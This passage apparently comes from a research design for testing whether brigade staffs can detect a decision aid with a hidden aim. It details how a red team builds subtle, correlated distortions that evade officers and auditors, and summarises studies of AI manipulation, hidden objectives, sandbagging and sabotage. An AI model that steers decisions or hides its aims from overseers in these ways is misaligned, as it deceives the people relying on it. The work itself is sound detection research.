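An aid's hidden aim matters when it produces correlated distortions in near-tied choices, which officers cannot catch one at a time. For errors they can catch that way, a practical officer could fairly object that speculating about the aim takes time away from the plan, because a hidden aim achieves nothing if the staff reject every bad recommendation.

The cause also determines what the staff should do next. Once they find the biased aid's defect, they can subtract 12 minutes from every southern travel time, rerun the earlier choices and keep using the aid. No such correction exists for the skewed aid, so the staff would have to withdraw it and review all its advice, including recommendations that looked sound.

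Engineers who protect industrial plants face a similar choice. In *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) point out that faults and attacks can have almost the same symptoms, but repair helps only with a fault. In an attack, somebody may be making working equipment look broken. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 security researchers, industrial control experts and plant engineers for *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, and 18 had no method for telling an attack from a fault. Mistaking a fault for an attack can shut down a whole unit unnecessarily, while the opposite mistake leads people to underestimate the damage. The interviews were few and done for an opinion paper, but a headquarters would face the same two risks. If it withdraws a repairable aid, it loses advice that is right 80% of the time, and if it tries to repair a skewed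 one, the aid continues to steer its decisions.

Withdrawing an aid may not end its influence either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people who had worked on a simulated diagnosis task with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. A staff that has heard for six sessions that the north is faster may keep choosing it without the aid, so the review should cover the officers' own assumptions as well as the aid's advice.

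### When to leave out the biased aid

With 40 staffs available, four arms would get ten each, and three would get 13. Researchers can drop the biased aid if they only want to know how much a skewed aid changes decisions, or whether officers follow its wrong advice more often than they follow random errors. They can also drop it if a pilot finds that almost nobody using the skewed aid reports an aim, since there would be few reports to explain away.

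Researchers need the biased aid if they want to claim that officers inferred a hidden aim. Without it, they could claim only that officers noticed the advice leaning north. If the study can include only three arms, it is better to drop the faulty aid, because the biased aid already matches the skewed one in the number, severity and direction of its errors.

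## Having a red team write the hidden aim and its distortions

The red team has to decide which recommendations the skewed aid distorts, by how much and in what form. If it made these choices by intuition, nobody could reproduce the aid or say how skewed it was. A scoring rule solves this by fixing in advance how much weight the aid gives its hidden aim relative to the mission.

### Turning the aim into a score

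The red team starts with an aim that conflicts with the mission only some of the time. One such aim is to send supplies north, since north is the better option in 48 of the 96 choices and an unskewed aid would also recommend it in those cases. Delaying every convoy would conflict with the mission in all 96, and officers would soon see that the aid was useless. An aim that never conflicted with the mission would do no harm and leave no evidence.

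The team then splits the aim into separate statements, so that scorers can later tell how much of it an officer has worked out. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a study of language models that report their own hidden objectives, does this in a task where an assistant steers flight bookings. The three details of the objective are that the assistant favours one airline, that the airline is American Airlines, and that the tickets are worse value. For the brigade, the details would be that the aid favours one route, that this is the northern route, and that convoys lose time because of it.

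Next, the team writes the aim as a number. Sabour and colleagues did this by promising their manipulative assistant 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. Those points don't limit how much harm the assistant may do along the way, so the brigade's red team adds a mission score and combines the two:

*U* = (1 − *w*) × mission + *w* × hidden aim

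*U* is the value the aid gives a route, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the hidden aim. The aid recommends whichever of the two routes has the higher *U*. At *w* = 0 it is an honest aid, and at *w* = 1 the mission has no effect on its recommendation.

The mission score is 100 for the faster route and falls linearly to 0 for a route 30 minutes slower, the largest gap in the study. The hidden-aim score is 100 for the north route and 0 for the south route. Suppose the south route is nine minutes faster one day, so it scores 100 on the mission and the north route scores 70.

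| Weight on the hidden aim (*w*) | *U* for north | *U* for south | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | South |
| 0.20 | 76 | 80 | South |
| 0.30 | 79 | 70 | North |

The ranking flips at *w* = 30/130, or about 0.23, where 70 + 30*w* equals 100 − 100*w*. More generally, when the south is *d* minutes faster, the aid recommends north if *d* is less than 30*w*/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 2/7 (about 0.29), that limit is 12 minutes, and the skewed aid goes wrong on the same 19 choices as the biased aid. Its touch rate, the share of its recommendations that are distorted, is 19 of 96, or 20%.

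The team also caps the loss it allows on any one decision. The cap has no effect with these simple scores, because *w* already limits the delay to 12 minutes, but it matters with more complicated ones. If the hidden-aim score counted double for a convoy of twice the usual size, the aid would accept a delay of up to 24 minutes to send that convoy north. A 12-minute cap prevents this, so that no single error is large enough to reveal that the aid is skewed and the harm stays equal to that in the other arms.

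*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) offers a precedent for combining an aim with a limit. Participants judged, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given an AI recommendation and an explanation of how much each fact had contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a model to predict how people respond to such explanations, then used it to alter the explanations and push people toward decisions biased against particular groups. The limit was that the altered explanations still had to support the AI's original recommendation. Decisions became significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, while ratings of the explanations' usefulness and transparency hardly changed. Li and Yin conclude from these ratings that people generally failed to notice anything abnormal, but they didn't ask participants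 whether they had.

### Judging each output alone

Before any staff uses the aid, the outside officers who check how visible the errors are also judge whether each distorted output could pass as honest work. They see each output without the others from its session. Each officer gets only a few distorted outputs, mixed with honest ones, because someone who read all 19 might notice that they favour the north. The red team rewrites any distorted output that the officers reject more often than they reject the honest ones.

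Henley's reported viability figures also came from rating plans one at a time, which hides a skew but is the right method for a plausibility check.

The experts need a scoring sheet that separates small flaws from fatal ones. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning by language models, weights errors by severity, includes vetoes and gives no credit for fluent writing. On the brigade's sheet, an output would lose a few points for a slightly pessimistic fuel estimate but fail outright for sending a truck over a bridge that can't carry it.

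The experts' scores could be combined using a method from wargames, in which referees decide what each player's move achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes the method. Everyone rates independently, then all reveal their ratings at the same moment. Groups of fewer than about twenty take the median, which limits the effect of one extreme rating, and record the spread. But when Epstein tried this with a panel of four AI judges, the spread did not predict which rulings were fragile. Close agreement among the brigade's experts may therefore be weak evidence that another panel would agree with them.

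Subtle distortions are plausible, since Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the software's own errors in the second sprint as subtle.

### Forms a distortion can take

Everything in the test material is fictional, including the roads, units and reports. This table shows five forms of distortion for a convoy that should go south.

| Form | Honest aid | Skewed aid |
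|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Lists south first | Lists north first |
| Omission | Reports repaired crossings on both routes | Reports only the northern repair |
| Stated confidence | Gives 80% confidence in both travel times | Gives 85% for the north and 65% for the south |
| Timing | Displays both patrol reports at the start | Displays the good news about the south just before the deadline |
| Map emphasis | Marks old ambush sites on both routes in grey | Marks the southern site in red |

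The scoring rule determines only the ranking, and the other forms make that ranking look reasonable. With omission, timing and map emphasis, every statement on the screen can be true, so an officer who checks each fact will find nothing wrong.

Evidence on how well these forms work is uneven. Li and Yin altered explanations, and they cite earlier work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that hid sensitive features led people to misplace their trust. Hiding features in this way is close to omission. For timing and map emphasis, the red team will have to rely on its own pilot studies. It shouldn't use trust ratings to decide whether officers in those studies have noticed a distortion. *When AI Persuades* (2026) gave more than 200 people misleading explanations for AI outputs, and their trust scores didn't fall substantially.

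A skewed aid can also spread one distortion across the staff. The intelligence, operations and logistics sections each work on part of the plan, and few officers check another section's figures. Suppose again that the southern route is nine minutes faster. The aid adds four minutes to it in each of three estimates: the threat estimate for intelligence, the crossing estimate for operations and the refuelling estimate for logistics. The 12 extra minutes make the northern route look three minutes faster.

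If honest estimates of this kind typically miss by about four minutes (one standard deviation), about one in six will be off by at least four minutes against the south. Three independent honest errors would total 12 minutes or more against the south only about one time in 24. An officer who sees one section's figure therefore has little reason to object, and the three sections also seem to confirm one another.

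The red team keeps the distortions correlated by listing on one worksheet the total shift each decision needs and each section's share of it. It varies the shares from session to session because, if the logistics figures always contained the whole error, officers could reasonably mistake the skewed aid for a biased one.

### Three ways to run the aid

The red team can write every output in advance, have a hidden person operate the aid, or instruct a language model to pursue the aim.

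| | Control | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | High, because the team writes every output | Limited, because the aid can't answer unexpected questions | Complete |
| Hidden human operator | Moderate, because the operator has rules but must improvise | Good in conversation, but slow with large amounts of data | Low, because operators tire and differ from one another |
| Language model | Low without outside limits | High, since staffs may use similar software | Variable, so the team has to measure it |

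Researchers call the use of a hidden operator the Wizard of Oz technique. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) dates the name to around 1980 and describes a person partly or fully mimicking a computer system that seems to run by itself. For the brigade, the main drawback is that the operator knows the aim and can see the officers' reactions. An operator who senses suspicion might unintentionally hold back, which would change the aid partway through the study.

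A language model can take over the operator's role. Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On LLM Wizards* that this costs less and is easier to scale. They used two studies to start working out how researchers can do it safely. A live model needs several checks before it can advise a staff.

The team should begin by running the model without the hidden aim, because it may already have preferences. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three off-the-shelf models in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, although nobody had given either model a hidden aim. These are older models, but newer ones could also have preferences that a red team might mistake for the effects of its hidden aim. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, participants sometimes switched to harmful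 financial options even after using the neutral assistant, in 28% of cases according to the results and 36% according to the abstract.

The touch rate also needs measuring, since a model with a hidden aim won't pursue it every time. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), open models pushed an assigned goal in 54.1% of replies when they could do so openly, but in only 26.2% when they had to hide it. If the brigade's model behaved similarly, a red team that planned for 19 distortions might get half as many for officers to find.

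Running the model several times on the same inputs shows how repeatable it is. Epstein did this with AI judges that ruled on 378 actions in a wargame. A second run changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when the judges adjusted a rulebook's figure, and 14 to 16% when they set the figure themselves. Refereeing differs from advising a staff, but the brigade could also benefit from giving its model figures to work from. The scoring rule could fix each ranking and every figure, leaving the model only to word them and answer questions. Ordinary software would then block any reply whose figures differed from the script or broke the cap.

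Finally, the team needs a record of what the model was trying to do in each reply. Smith and colleagues had their agent choose at most one tactic before it wrote, and they saved that plan. They had also tried identifying tactics from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately over 100 replies, with kappas from 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model given the same task barely agreed with them.

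Planning may also change how the model behaves. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a hackathon study, assistants that planned ahead were subtler, and users complied with them more often. The users were also language models, so officers may react differently. Still, if the skewed aid plans before each reply, the honest, faulty and biased aids should too.

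The fixed script is the best choice for the main brigade study. All 96 choices are known in advance, and the comparison between arms depends on giving every staff exactly the intended errors. A live model makes more sense in a follow-up where officers can question the aid freely.

### Separate roles and frozen material

The people who write the distortions shouldn't run the sessions or score the answers. A red-team member in the room could give the aim away by watching too closely when a distorted map appeared, and one who scored the answers might read too much into a vague remark about the north. AI researchers already separate these roles when they test auditing methods. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 project that trained a language model with a hidden objective and tested eight auditing techniques in a blind game.

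In the brigade study, one person outside all three groups holds the key that shows which staff has which aid. The session staff know the timetable and the rules for stopping a session, but not which arm they are running. Scorers see transcripts without the arm's name.

The people who announce when convoys arrive need the same treatment. Epstein cites Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that a wargame's referees are its dominant players because they control the reality everyone else sees. A controller who knew the aid was skewed might describe a late northern convoy more vividly than a late southern one. The researchers should set the arrival times in a table beforehand, and the announcements should follow a standard form.

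The red team should run a pilot before it settles anything else. Smith and colleagues, for example, made their agent subtler after pilot participants recognised its intent unaided. The brigade's red team should write down beforehand what would count as too obvious, such as most pilot staffs naming the northern aim by the second session. If the aim proves too obvious, the team can lower *w*, tighten the cap or replace particular distortions. Pilot staffs can't take part in the main study, and their results stay out of its analysis.

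The red team then freezes its material by giving someone outside the study a copy of the scoring rule, the value of *w*, the cap, all 96 recommendations from each aid and the fallback distortions for session 7. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files, lets others confirm later that the team used the same versions. If the aid uses a live model, the team also has to freeze the model version, settings and instructions, which is easier if it runs the model on its own computers. Without a freeze, a team that saw early staffs detect the distortions could keep making them subtler until nobody did, and the final detection rate would mean very little.

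### Whether the aid should react to scrutiny

A real misaligned system might hold back when somebody starts checking its work. Researchers have studied the related problem of when an attacker should give wrong advice. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, asked 225 online workers to identify birds in photographs with an AI's help. They altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the AI would get them wrong. They chose these photographs at random for some participants, and for others chose ones that people would probably feel sure about.

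The AI was right about all ten photographs that followed. Participants relied on it significantly less if its earlier errors had been on photographs that people felt sure about. Their stated trust fell further too, but that difference was only marginally significant.

That attacker wanted to destroy trust, whereas a skewed aid has to keep it. The result suggests that the red team should put its distortions where officers feel unsure. The scoring rule already does something like this, since it distorts only close choices. But officers don't always feel unsure about close choices, so the red team should ask pilot officers how confident they are.

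Lu and colleagues also designed an algorithm that estimates a person's trust from the advice they have accepted and rejected, then decides whether to attack next. Each attack carries a penalty, partly for the risk of exposure. The algorithm generally matched or beat simpler strategies, but only against simulated people.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real teams. Groups of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant, dividing points according to whose answer they trusted. For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered with 75% accuracy. For the next 15, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie, and it lied by backing the team's most accurate player when that player was wrong. The 13 teams that faced a version trained on data from players scored significantly lower than without attacks (*p* < 0.01).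 The other 12 teams faced a version built on a psychological theory of trust, and their drop in score was not significant (*p* = 0.12). Players learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done significant harm.

The assistant in the trivia game aimed to lower the score rather than push a particular answer, and the players learned the right answer after every round. A brigade staff may never learn how the route they rejected would have gone, so an aid that reacts to trust could mislead them for longer than it could mislead the trivia players.

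Even so, the main study's aid shouldn't react to individual staffs. If it distorted less whenever officers opened the source data, a staff that checked the data often might encounter 10 distortions, while one that rarely did encountered 19. The first staff would have less evidence of the hidden aim, so the study could rate the more careful officers as worse at detecting a skewed aid.

Adaptation can also change people's behaviour when there is no hidden aim. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a helpful assistant that responded to users' trust cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. If only the skewed aid adapted, its difference from the biased aid would combine the effects of the aim and the adaptation. The fallback distortions in session 7 avoid unequal evidence because every staff enters the corrected travel times at the same point. A follow-up could compare an adaptive skewed aid with an adaptive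 honest one.

This choice gives officers an easier opponent, because the aid never reacts to them individually. Officers who find its aim might still miss the aim of an aid that reacts to each of them.

### Whether a red team is a fair stand-in

A human red team may be much weaker than a real misaligned system. The team writes a few dozen distortions over several weeks, while a capable model could tailor thousands of outputs to particular officers. The trivia experiment suggests that skill in tailoring matters, because the two versions of the assistant had similar goals and only the one trained on players' data did significant harm.

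The red team could also be too strong a stand-in for a misaligned system. It knows the right answer to every choice, it has tested its distortions on similar officers, and its only purpose is to build a subtle aid. A misaligned system may not be hiding anything. The program in the coin experiment, for example, did nothing to disguise where it was going.

Sabour and colleagues have evidence that crafting manipulation more carefully doesn't always make it more effective. Giving their assistant a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched to harmful options. The rate in financial scenarios was 61.4% without the list and 59.6% with it, and the difference in emotional scenarios was even smaller. But both versions used the same language model, which may have been able to use the tactics without the list.

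Nobody can say how strong a future misaligned system will be, so it is better to test several strengths and report each than to try to match it. The scoring rule makes this easy, because changing *w* changes both the number and size of the distortions.

| *w* | Longest delay the aid accepts | Distorted recommendations out of 96 | Average delay per distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (0.17) | 6 minutes | About 10 | 3 minutes |
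| 2/7 (0.29) | 12 minutes | About 19 | 6 minutes |
| 3/8 (0.38) | 18 minutes | About 29 | 9 minutes |

If staffs usually identify the aim at 3/8 but rarely at 1/6, researchers can estimate how strong the steering must be before a staff notices it. This is more useful than a single detection rate, which depends on the strength the red team chose.

However, *w* measures only how much of the mission the aid gives up, not how well it hides the loss. Two aids with the same *w* could differ greatly in how easy they are to detect if one leaves out a report and the other displays a clumsily falsified travel time. A second red team, or a language model working under the same rule and cap, could write another set of distortions for the same 19 choices. If staffs catch one set far more often than the other, the detection rate depends as much on the writers as on the officers.

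## Checking that the hidden aim can be discovered

A staff can also miss a hidden aim because nothing it saw could have revealed one. If the skewed aid distorted only two of its 96 recommendations and no staff suspected anything, the researchers would learn almost nothing about the officers, because even a perfect analyst would probably have missed the aim. Before the first session, the researchers should check that the material contains enough evidence to reveal the aim, first with a calculation and then by asking analysts to look for it.

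### What a perfect observer could work out

The calculation assumes an ideal observer who knows how each aid behaves, forgets nothing and draws the right conclusion from the evidence. A staff could do better on the same evidence only by luck. If the ideal observer would need more choices than the study contains to find the aim, a staff's failure to find it means little.

In the simplest version, the observer sees only which route the aid recommends. The honest aid recommends north 50% of the time and the skewed aid 70%. A northern recommendation is therefore 1.4 times as probable from the skewed aid as from the honest one (70 ÷ 50), and a southern one is 0.6 times as probable (30 ÷ 50). Both numbers are likelihood ratios, the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The ratios for independent observations multiply, so a session with six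 northern and two southern recommendations gives 1.4⁶ × 0.6², or about 2.7, which is only weak evidence of a skew.

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each northern recommendation then adds 0.336 to the evidence for a skewed aid, and each southern one subtracts 0.511. If the aid really is skewed, the average gain per choice is

*D* = 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 ≈ 0.082 nats

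This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation typically provides for the true explanation over its rival. A nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural ones. For a skewed aid that recommends north with probability *p* and an honest one that does so with probability *q*, the general formula is

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

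If *p* equals *q*, *D* is zero and no number of observations will help.

The observer also needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is enough. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, supplied one, which Zhang, Mei and Cummings (2022), in *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians*, trace to wartime testing of anti-aircraft gunnery. After each choice, the observer updates the running total of evidence. If it reaches an upper limit, the observer declares the aid skewed, and if it falls to a lower limit, honest. Otherwise the observer waits for the next choice. The limits depend on the false alarm rate (*α*) and the miss rate (*β*) that the researchers will accept:

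- upper limit = ln((1 − *β*)/*α*)
- lower limit = ln(*β*/(1 − *α*))

With 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25. When the aid is skewed, the total ends at the upper limit 90% of the time and at the lower one 10% of the time, so the final total averages 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 2.38. The total rises by an average of 0.082 per choice, so reaching a limit takes about 29 choices, or four sessions of eight. When the aid is not skewed, it takes about 23 choices.

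Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this one. A test that fixed the number of choices in advance would need a little over 50 here. But 29 is an average, and some runs will take much longer. It is also slightly too low, because the total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* explains.

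All 29 choices must be informative decisions, meaning that honest and skewed aids would make different recommendations often enough to give evidence of which one is in use. The brigade's 96 choices all qualify because the routes are close in travel time. If the northern route were an hour faster, both aids would recommend it, and the choice would lengthen the study without adding evidence.

### Weaker skews and more possible aims

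The calculation so far assumes that the observer considers only one hidden aim, but officers might wonder whether the aid favours a route, a unit or a fuel supplier, or is designed to make convoys arrive late. An observer who tests 20 possible aims at 5% each has 20 chances of a false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the aims, testing each at 0.25%, which raises the upper limit from 2.89 to 5.89.

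This table shows both versions applied to the three strengths of skewed aid the red team might build, where *w* is the weight on the hidden aim.

| *w* | Recommends north | Divergence per choice | Choices needed, one possible aim | Choices needed, 20 possible aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 60% | 0.020 nats | 118 | 252 |
| 2/7 | 70% | 0.082 nats | 29 | 62 |
| 3/8 | 80% | 0.193 nats | 12 | 26 |

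At *w* = 1/6, even an observer checking for only one possible aim needs 118 choices on average, more than the campaign's 96. If staffs rarely find the aim at that strength, the researchers can't blame the officers from the recommendations alone. At the main aid's *w* of 2/7, an observer considering 20 possible aims can still find the right one during the campaign, but would typically need eight of the 12 sessions.

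Adding possible aims requires relatively few extra choices. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives the general rule that the number of observations a sequential test needs is about log(1/*α*) divided by the divergence. Going from one aim to 20 adds 33 choices, and going from 20 to 400 would add only about 33 more. Dividing the limit evenly is also cautious. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) reports simulations in which a less rigid procedure needed fewer observations.

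Thinking of the right aim is the harder problem for people. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) examined language models trained to secretly serve someone's interests. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques found nothing until they knew whom the models served.

Ten recommendations are far too few to reveal a 70% lean reliably. An observer who raised the alarm at eight or more northern recommendations out of ten would detect the skewed aid 38% of the time and wrongly flag an unskewed one 5.5% of the time. Raising the threshold to nine would cut false alarms to 1% but detect only 15% of skewed aids. If researchers planted this lean in a task as short as Kahn and colleagues' ten aircraft identifications, and showed participants only the recommendations, most could miss it without making any mistake. The 200 trials that Parasuraman and colleagues ran with their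 imperfect aid would be ample.

### Separating the skewed aid from the faulty and biased ones

The easiest comparison is between a skewed aid and an honest one. An observer who could also check the source data would rule out the honest aid at the first planted error, and then have to decide between the skewed and faulty aids. The skewed aid's errors all go north, while the faulty aid's go either way, so each northern error is twice as probable from the skewed aid. Five northern errors in a row give a likelihood ratio of 32, which exceeds the upper limit of 18 (natural logarithm 2.89). With 19 errors in 96 choices, five errors take about 25 choices to appear.

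The biased aid is harder to rule out because it gives the same recommendations as the skewed aid for the first six sessions. The divergence between them is zero, so the ideal observer cannot tell which aid is in use even after seeing all 48 choices. Before session 7, the observer can tell them apart only by checking which estimates contain the errors.

Once the staff enter the correct travel times, the biased aid drops to choosing the north about 50% of the time, while the skewed aid stays near 70%. Telling the two apart then takes another 29 choices on average, which fits into the remaining 48. Testing 20 aims from scratch would take 62, which is too many, but by session 7 an attentive staff should already know that the errors favour the north and have only that aim left to test. A staff that starts paying attention in session 10 has 24 choices left, so the researchers shouldn't expect a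 confident answer from it.

### Where the calculation is too optimistic

Zhang and colleagues point out that the sample-size formula assumes independent and identically distributed observations, and the brigade's choices may not meet that assumption. If heavy rain in one session makes the north better for most convoys, eight northern recommendations may all be due to the rain. With a correlation of just 0.1 between choices in the same session, the usual correction for clustered data divides the 96 choices by 1.7, leaving the equivalent of about 56 independent choices, fewer than the 62 needed for 20 aims. Shuffling the choices across sessions would remove much of this problem.

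The ideal observer also has all the evidence in one place. When the aid spreads a distortion equally over three staff sections' estimates, each section has at most a third of the evidence from those figures, and the sections can pool it only if somebody thinks to compare their estimates. Statisticians have studied versions of this problem in which the data are split among observers, and *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* notes that the standard method for finding the best stopping rule doesn't always carry over easily. The researchers can at least repeat the calculation for each section's own figures. If the ideal observer can discover the aim only from the pooled figures, the study tests whether the staff share information as well as whether they can recognise an aim.

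The most serious limit is that officers may not know how often an honest aid would recommend north. The ideal observer knows that it would do so half the time, but a staff in unfamiliar country might reasonably think that the north is better on 70% of days. In that case, the staff couldn't detect the hidden aim from the recommendations alone. They could learn the honest rate by first working with an aid they know to be honest, but comparing two unknown rates with the same error limits would take about 100 choices with each aid, for a test of fixed size. It would be easier to tell every staff in the background briefing that past convoys found each route faster about equally often. Otherwise, the researchers should base the calculation on evidence that officers can check, such as the source data and arrival times.

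### Asking analysts to find the aim

Even a calculation that allows for all this can't show whether people would think to look at the right things. Before the study begins, the researchers should therefore run a blind audit in which analysts search complete logs for a hidden aim without knowing which aid they have.

The best-known precedent is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model blind, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This shows that outsiders can discover a deliberately concealed aim, although four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that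 an AI investigator given the same task succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it fixed on early ideas. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

The game didn't include harmless models built to look suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) added them in a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. The auditors received two underperforming models and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, they had accused all three harmless models and missed one of the underperforming ones. They were then allowed to retrain the models as a test, but after another 80 hours they still had only two of the five right. If the game had contained only the two underperforming models, the auditors' first attempt would have scored one out of two instead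 of one out of five. The brigade's faulty and biased aids can serve the same purpose as the harmless models, so the analysts need logs from all four arms.

A newer study is closer to the brigade's situation because its auditors had a full record of the work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher stood in for a misaligned AI. The researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then repeated them aiming for a wrong conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each. They had the code, results, logged commands and help from AI models, and they could rerun experiments.

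Given one sabotaged and one honest project, auditors rated the sabotaged one more suspicious only 59% of the time, little better than chance. They fully identified 17% of the planted flaws they encountered, and 16 of the 33 flaws went entirely unidentified. Finding one flaw didn't reliably lead auditors to the others. In one project, four of five auditors fully explained one serious flaw, but none found the other two.

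The brigade's analysts may have an easier job than auditors of sabotaged research, who have no simple count to rely on. The analysts are looking for a common direction across 96 similar choices, and counting the northern recommendations would partly reveal it. Still, Shenoy and colleagues show that a complete log doesn't guarantee discovery, so a failed audit doesn't prove that the evidence was missing. Only the ideal-observer calculation can help determine whether it was.

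Their results also suggest that the brigade study should have several analysts work separately on each log. With half credit for partial answers, the average score for identifying flaws rose from 22% for one auditor to 47% when the researchers took the best answer from each project's three to six auditors. AI models could join the analysts, since Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws without being able to run experiments.

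AI analysts can also invent aims. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor had to describe a model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the model had no planted quirk, the auditor reached the right conclusion in about half of cases under two sets of instructions. Under a third set, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor was right in only 8% of cases and typically invented an aim of keeping users engaged. The experimenters should likewise tell the brigade's analysts that some aids have no hidden aim, and should first ask them whether there is one.

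Audits do better when a model doesn't hide its aim. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which a person and an AI agent examined three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly, along with two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the others. The brigade could include a similar check by giving a few analysts a version of the aid at *w* = 3/8. If they can't find the aim in that version, the problem is probably in the logs or the instructions.

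### Running the audit for the brigade

Twenty-four analysts would be enough for a basic audit, with six assigned to each aid and each analyst working alone. They should have planning experience but no connection with the red team, and none of them can join the main study. Each receives the log of one pilot staff's full campaign, including the source data, the screens and the corrections in session 7. Each analyst then states whether the aid had a hidden aim, what it was if so, and which evidence persuaded them.

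Each analyst should give one final answer. Sheshadri and colleagues let their AI investigator make ten guesses and counted a success if any was right. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but in this experiment ten different guesses from a list of 20 aims would include the right one half the time by chance.

The researchers should write down the pass mark beforehand. For example, the check might pass if at least four of the six analysts with the skewed aid name the northern aim and no more than one of the six with the biased aid claims that the aid had an aim. Groups this small can reveal a badly designed aid, but their results can't be used to estimate a detection rate or decide how many staffs the main study needs.

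If the analysts pass, the evidence is in the logs, but they have far more time than a busy staff and can see all 12 sessions at once. A second group of analysts should therefore receive only the screens that the pilot officers opened. If the first group finds the aim and the second doesn't, the officers may not be collecting the evidence, and the researchers could make the source data easier to reach.

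If both groups fail even though 29 choices should be enough according to the calculation, their notes may show why. Perhaps nobody counted the routes, or everyone blamed the weather. The researchers could still go ahead, but a staff's failure would then show only that this aim is hard for people to find, not that officers are especially bad at finding it. If the calculation fails as well, the red team has to raise *w* or replace choices that give no evidence, and new analysts have to repeat the audit before the material is frozen.

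## Setting how common skewed aids are and what officers are told

Once the material passes its audit, the researchers have to decide how many staffs get the skewed aid and what to tell officers about it. These decisions affect how readily officers suspect an aid and how often their suspicions are right.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The base rate of skewed aids is the share of aids in a study that are skewed. In the brigade study it is 25%, because ten of the 40 staffs use a skewed aid. The believed rate is the share that officers think are skewed, which may be close to zero if nobody has raised the possibility. The touch rate is the share of a skewed aid's recommendations that are distorted, which is 20% in the brigade study.

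Skewed aids distort 5% of all recommendations in the study (the base rate multiplied by the touch rate). But officers who heard only that figure wouldn't know what to do. If one aid in four distorts a fifth of its advice, they should find and withdraw those aids, but if every aid distorts a twentieth, swapping one for another would achieve nothing.

The touch rate determines how much evidence a staff receives. Halving it to 10% raises the number of choices an ideal observer needs from 29 to 118. The believed rate affects how much evidence officers want before they accuse an aid. The base rate affects how often an accusation is correct. It has no direct effect on a staff that uses one aid for the whole campaign, because that staff never sees the other 39.

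The ideal observer also shows how much the believed rate should matter. An observer who starts with even odds is about 95% sure that the aid is skewed when the evidence reaches the upper limit of 2.89 nats. To be equally sure, someone who believes one aid in ten is skewed needs another 2.2 nats (ln 9), and someone who believes one in a hundred is skewed needs another 4.6 (ln 99). At 0.082 nats per choice, these take about 27 and 56 extra choices, for totals of roughly 56 and 85. A staff that believes one aid in a hundred is skewed could therefore be right to say nothing until the eleventh of the 12 sessions.

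### What an accusation is worth

Suppose that staffs accuse 80% of skewed aids (the hit rate, *H*) and 10% of the others (the false alarm rate, *F*). If *b* is the base rate, the chance that an accused aid really is skewed, called the positive predictive value, is

*bH* ÷ (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

This table applies the formula to 1,000 aids.

| Base rate | Skewed aids | Correct accusations | False accusations | Chance that an accused aid is skewed |
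|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

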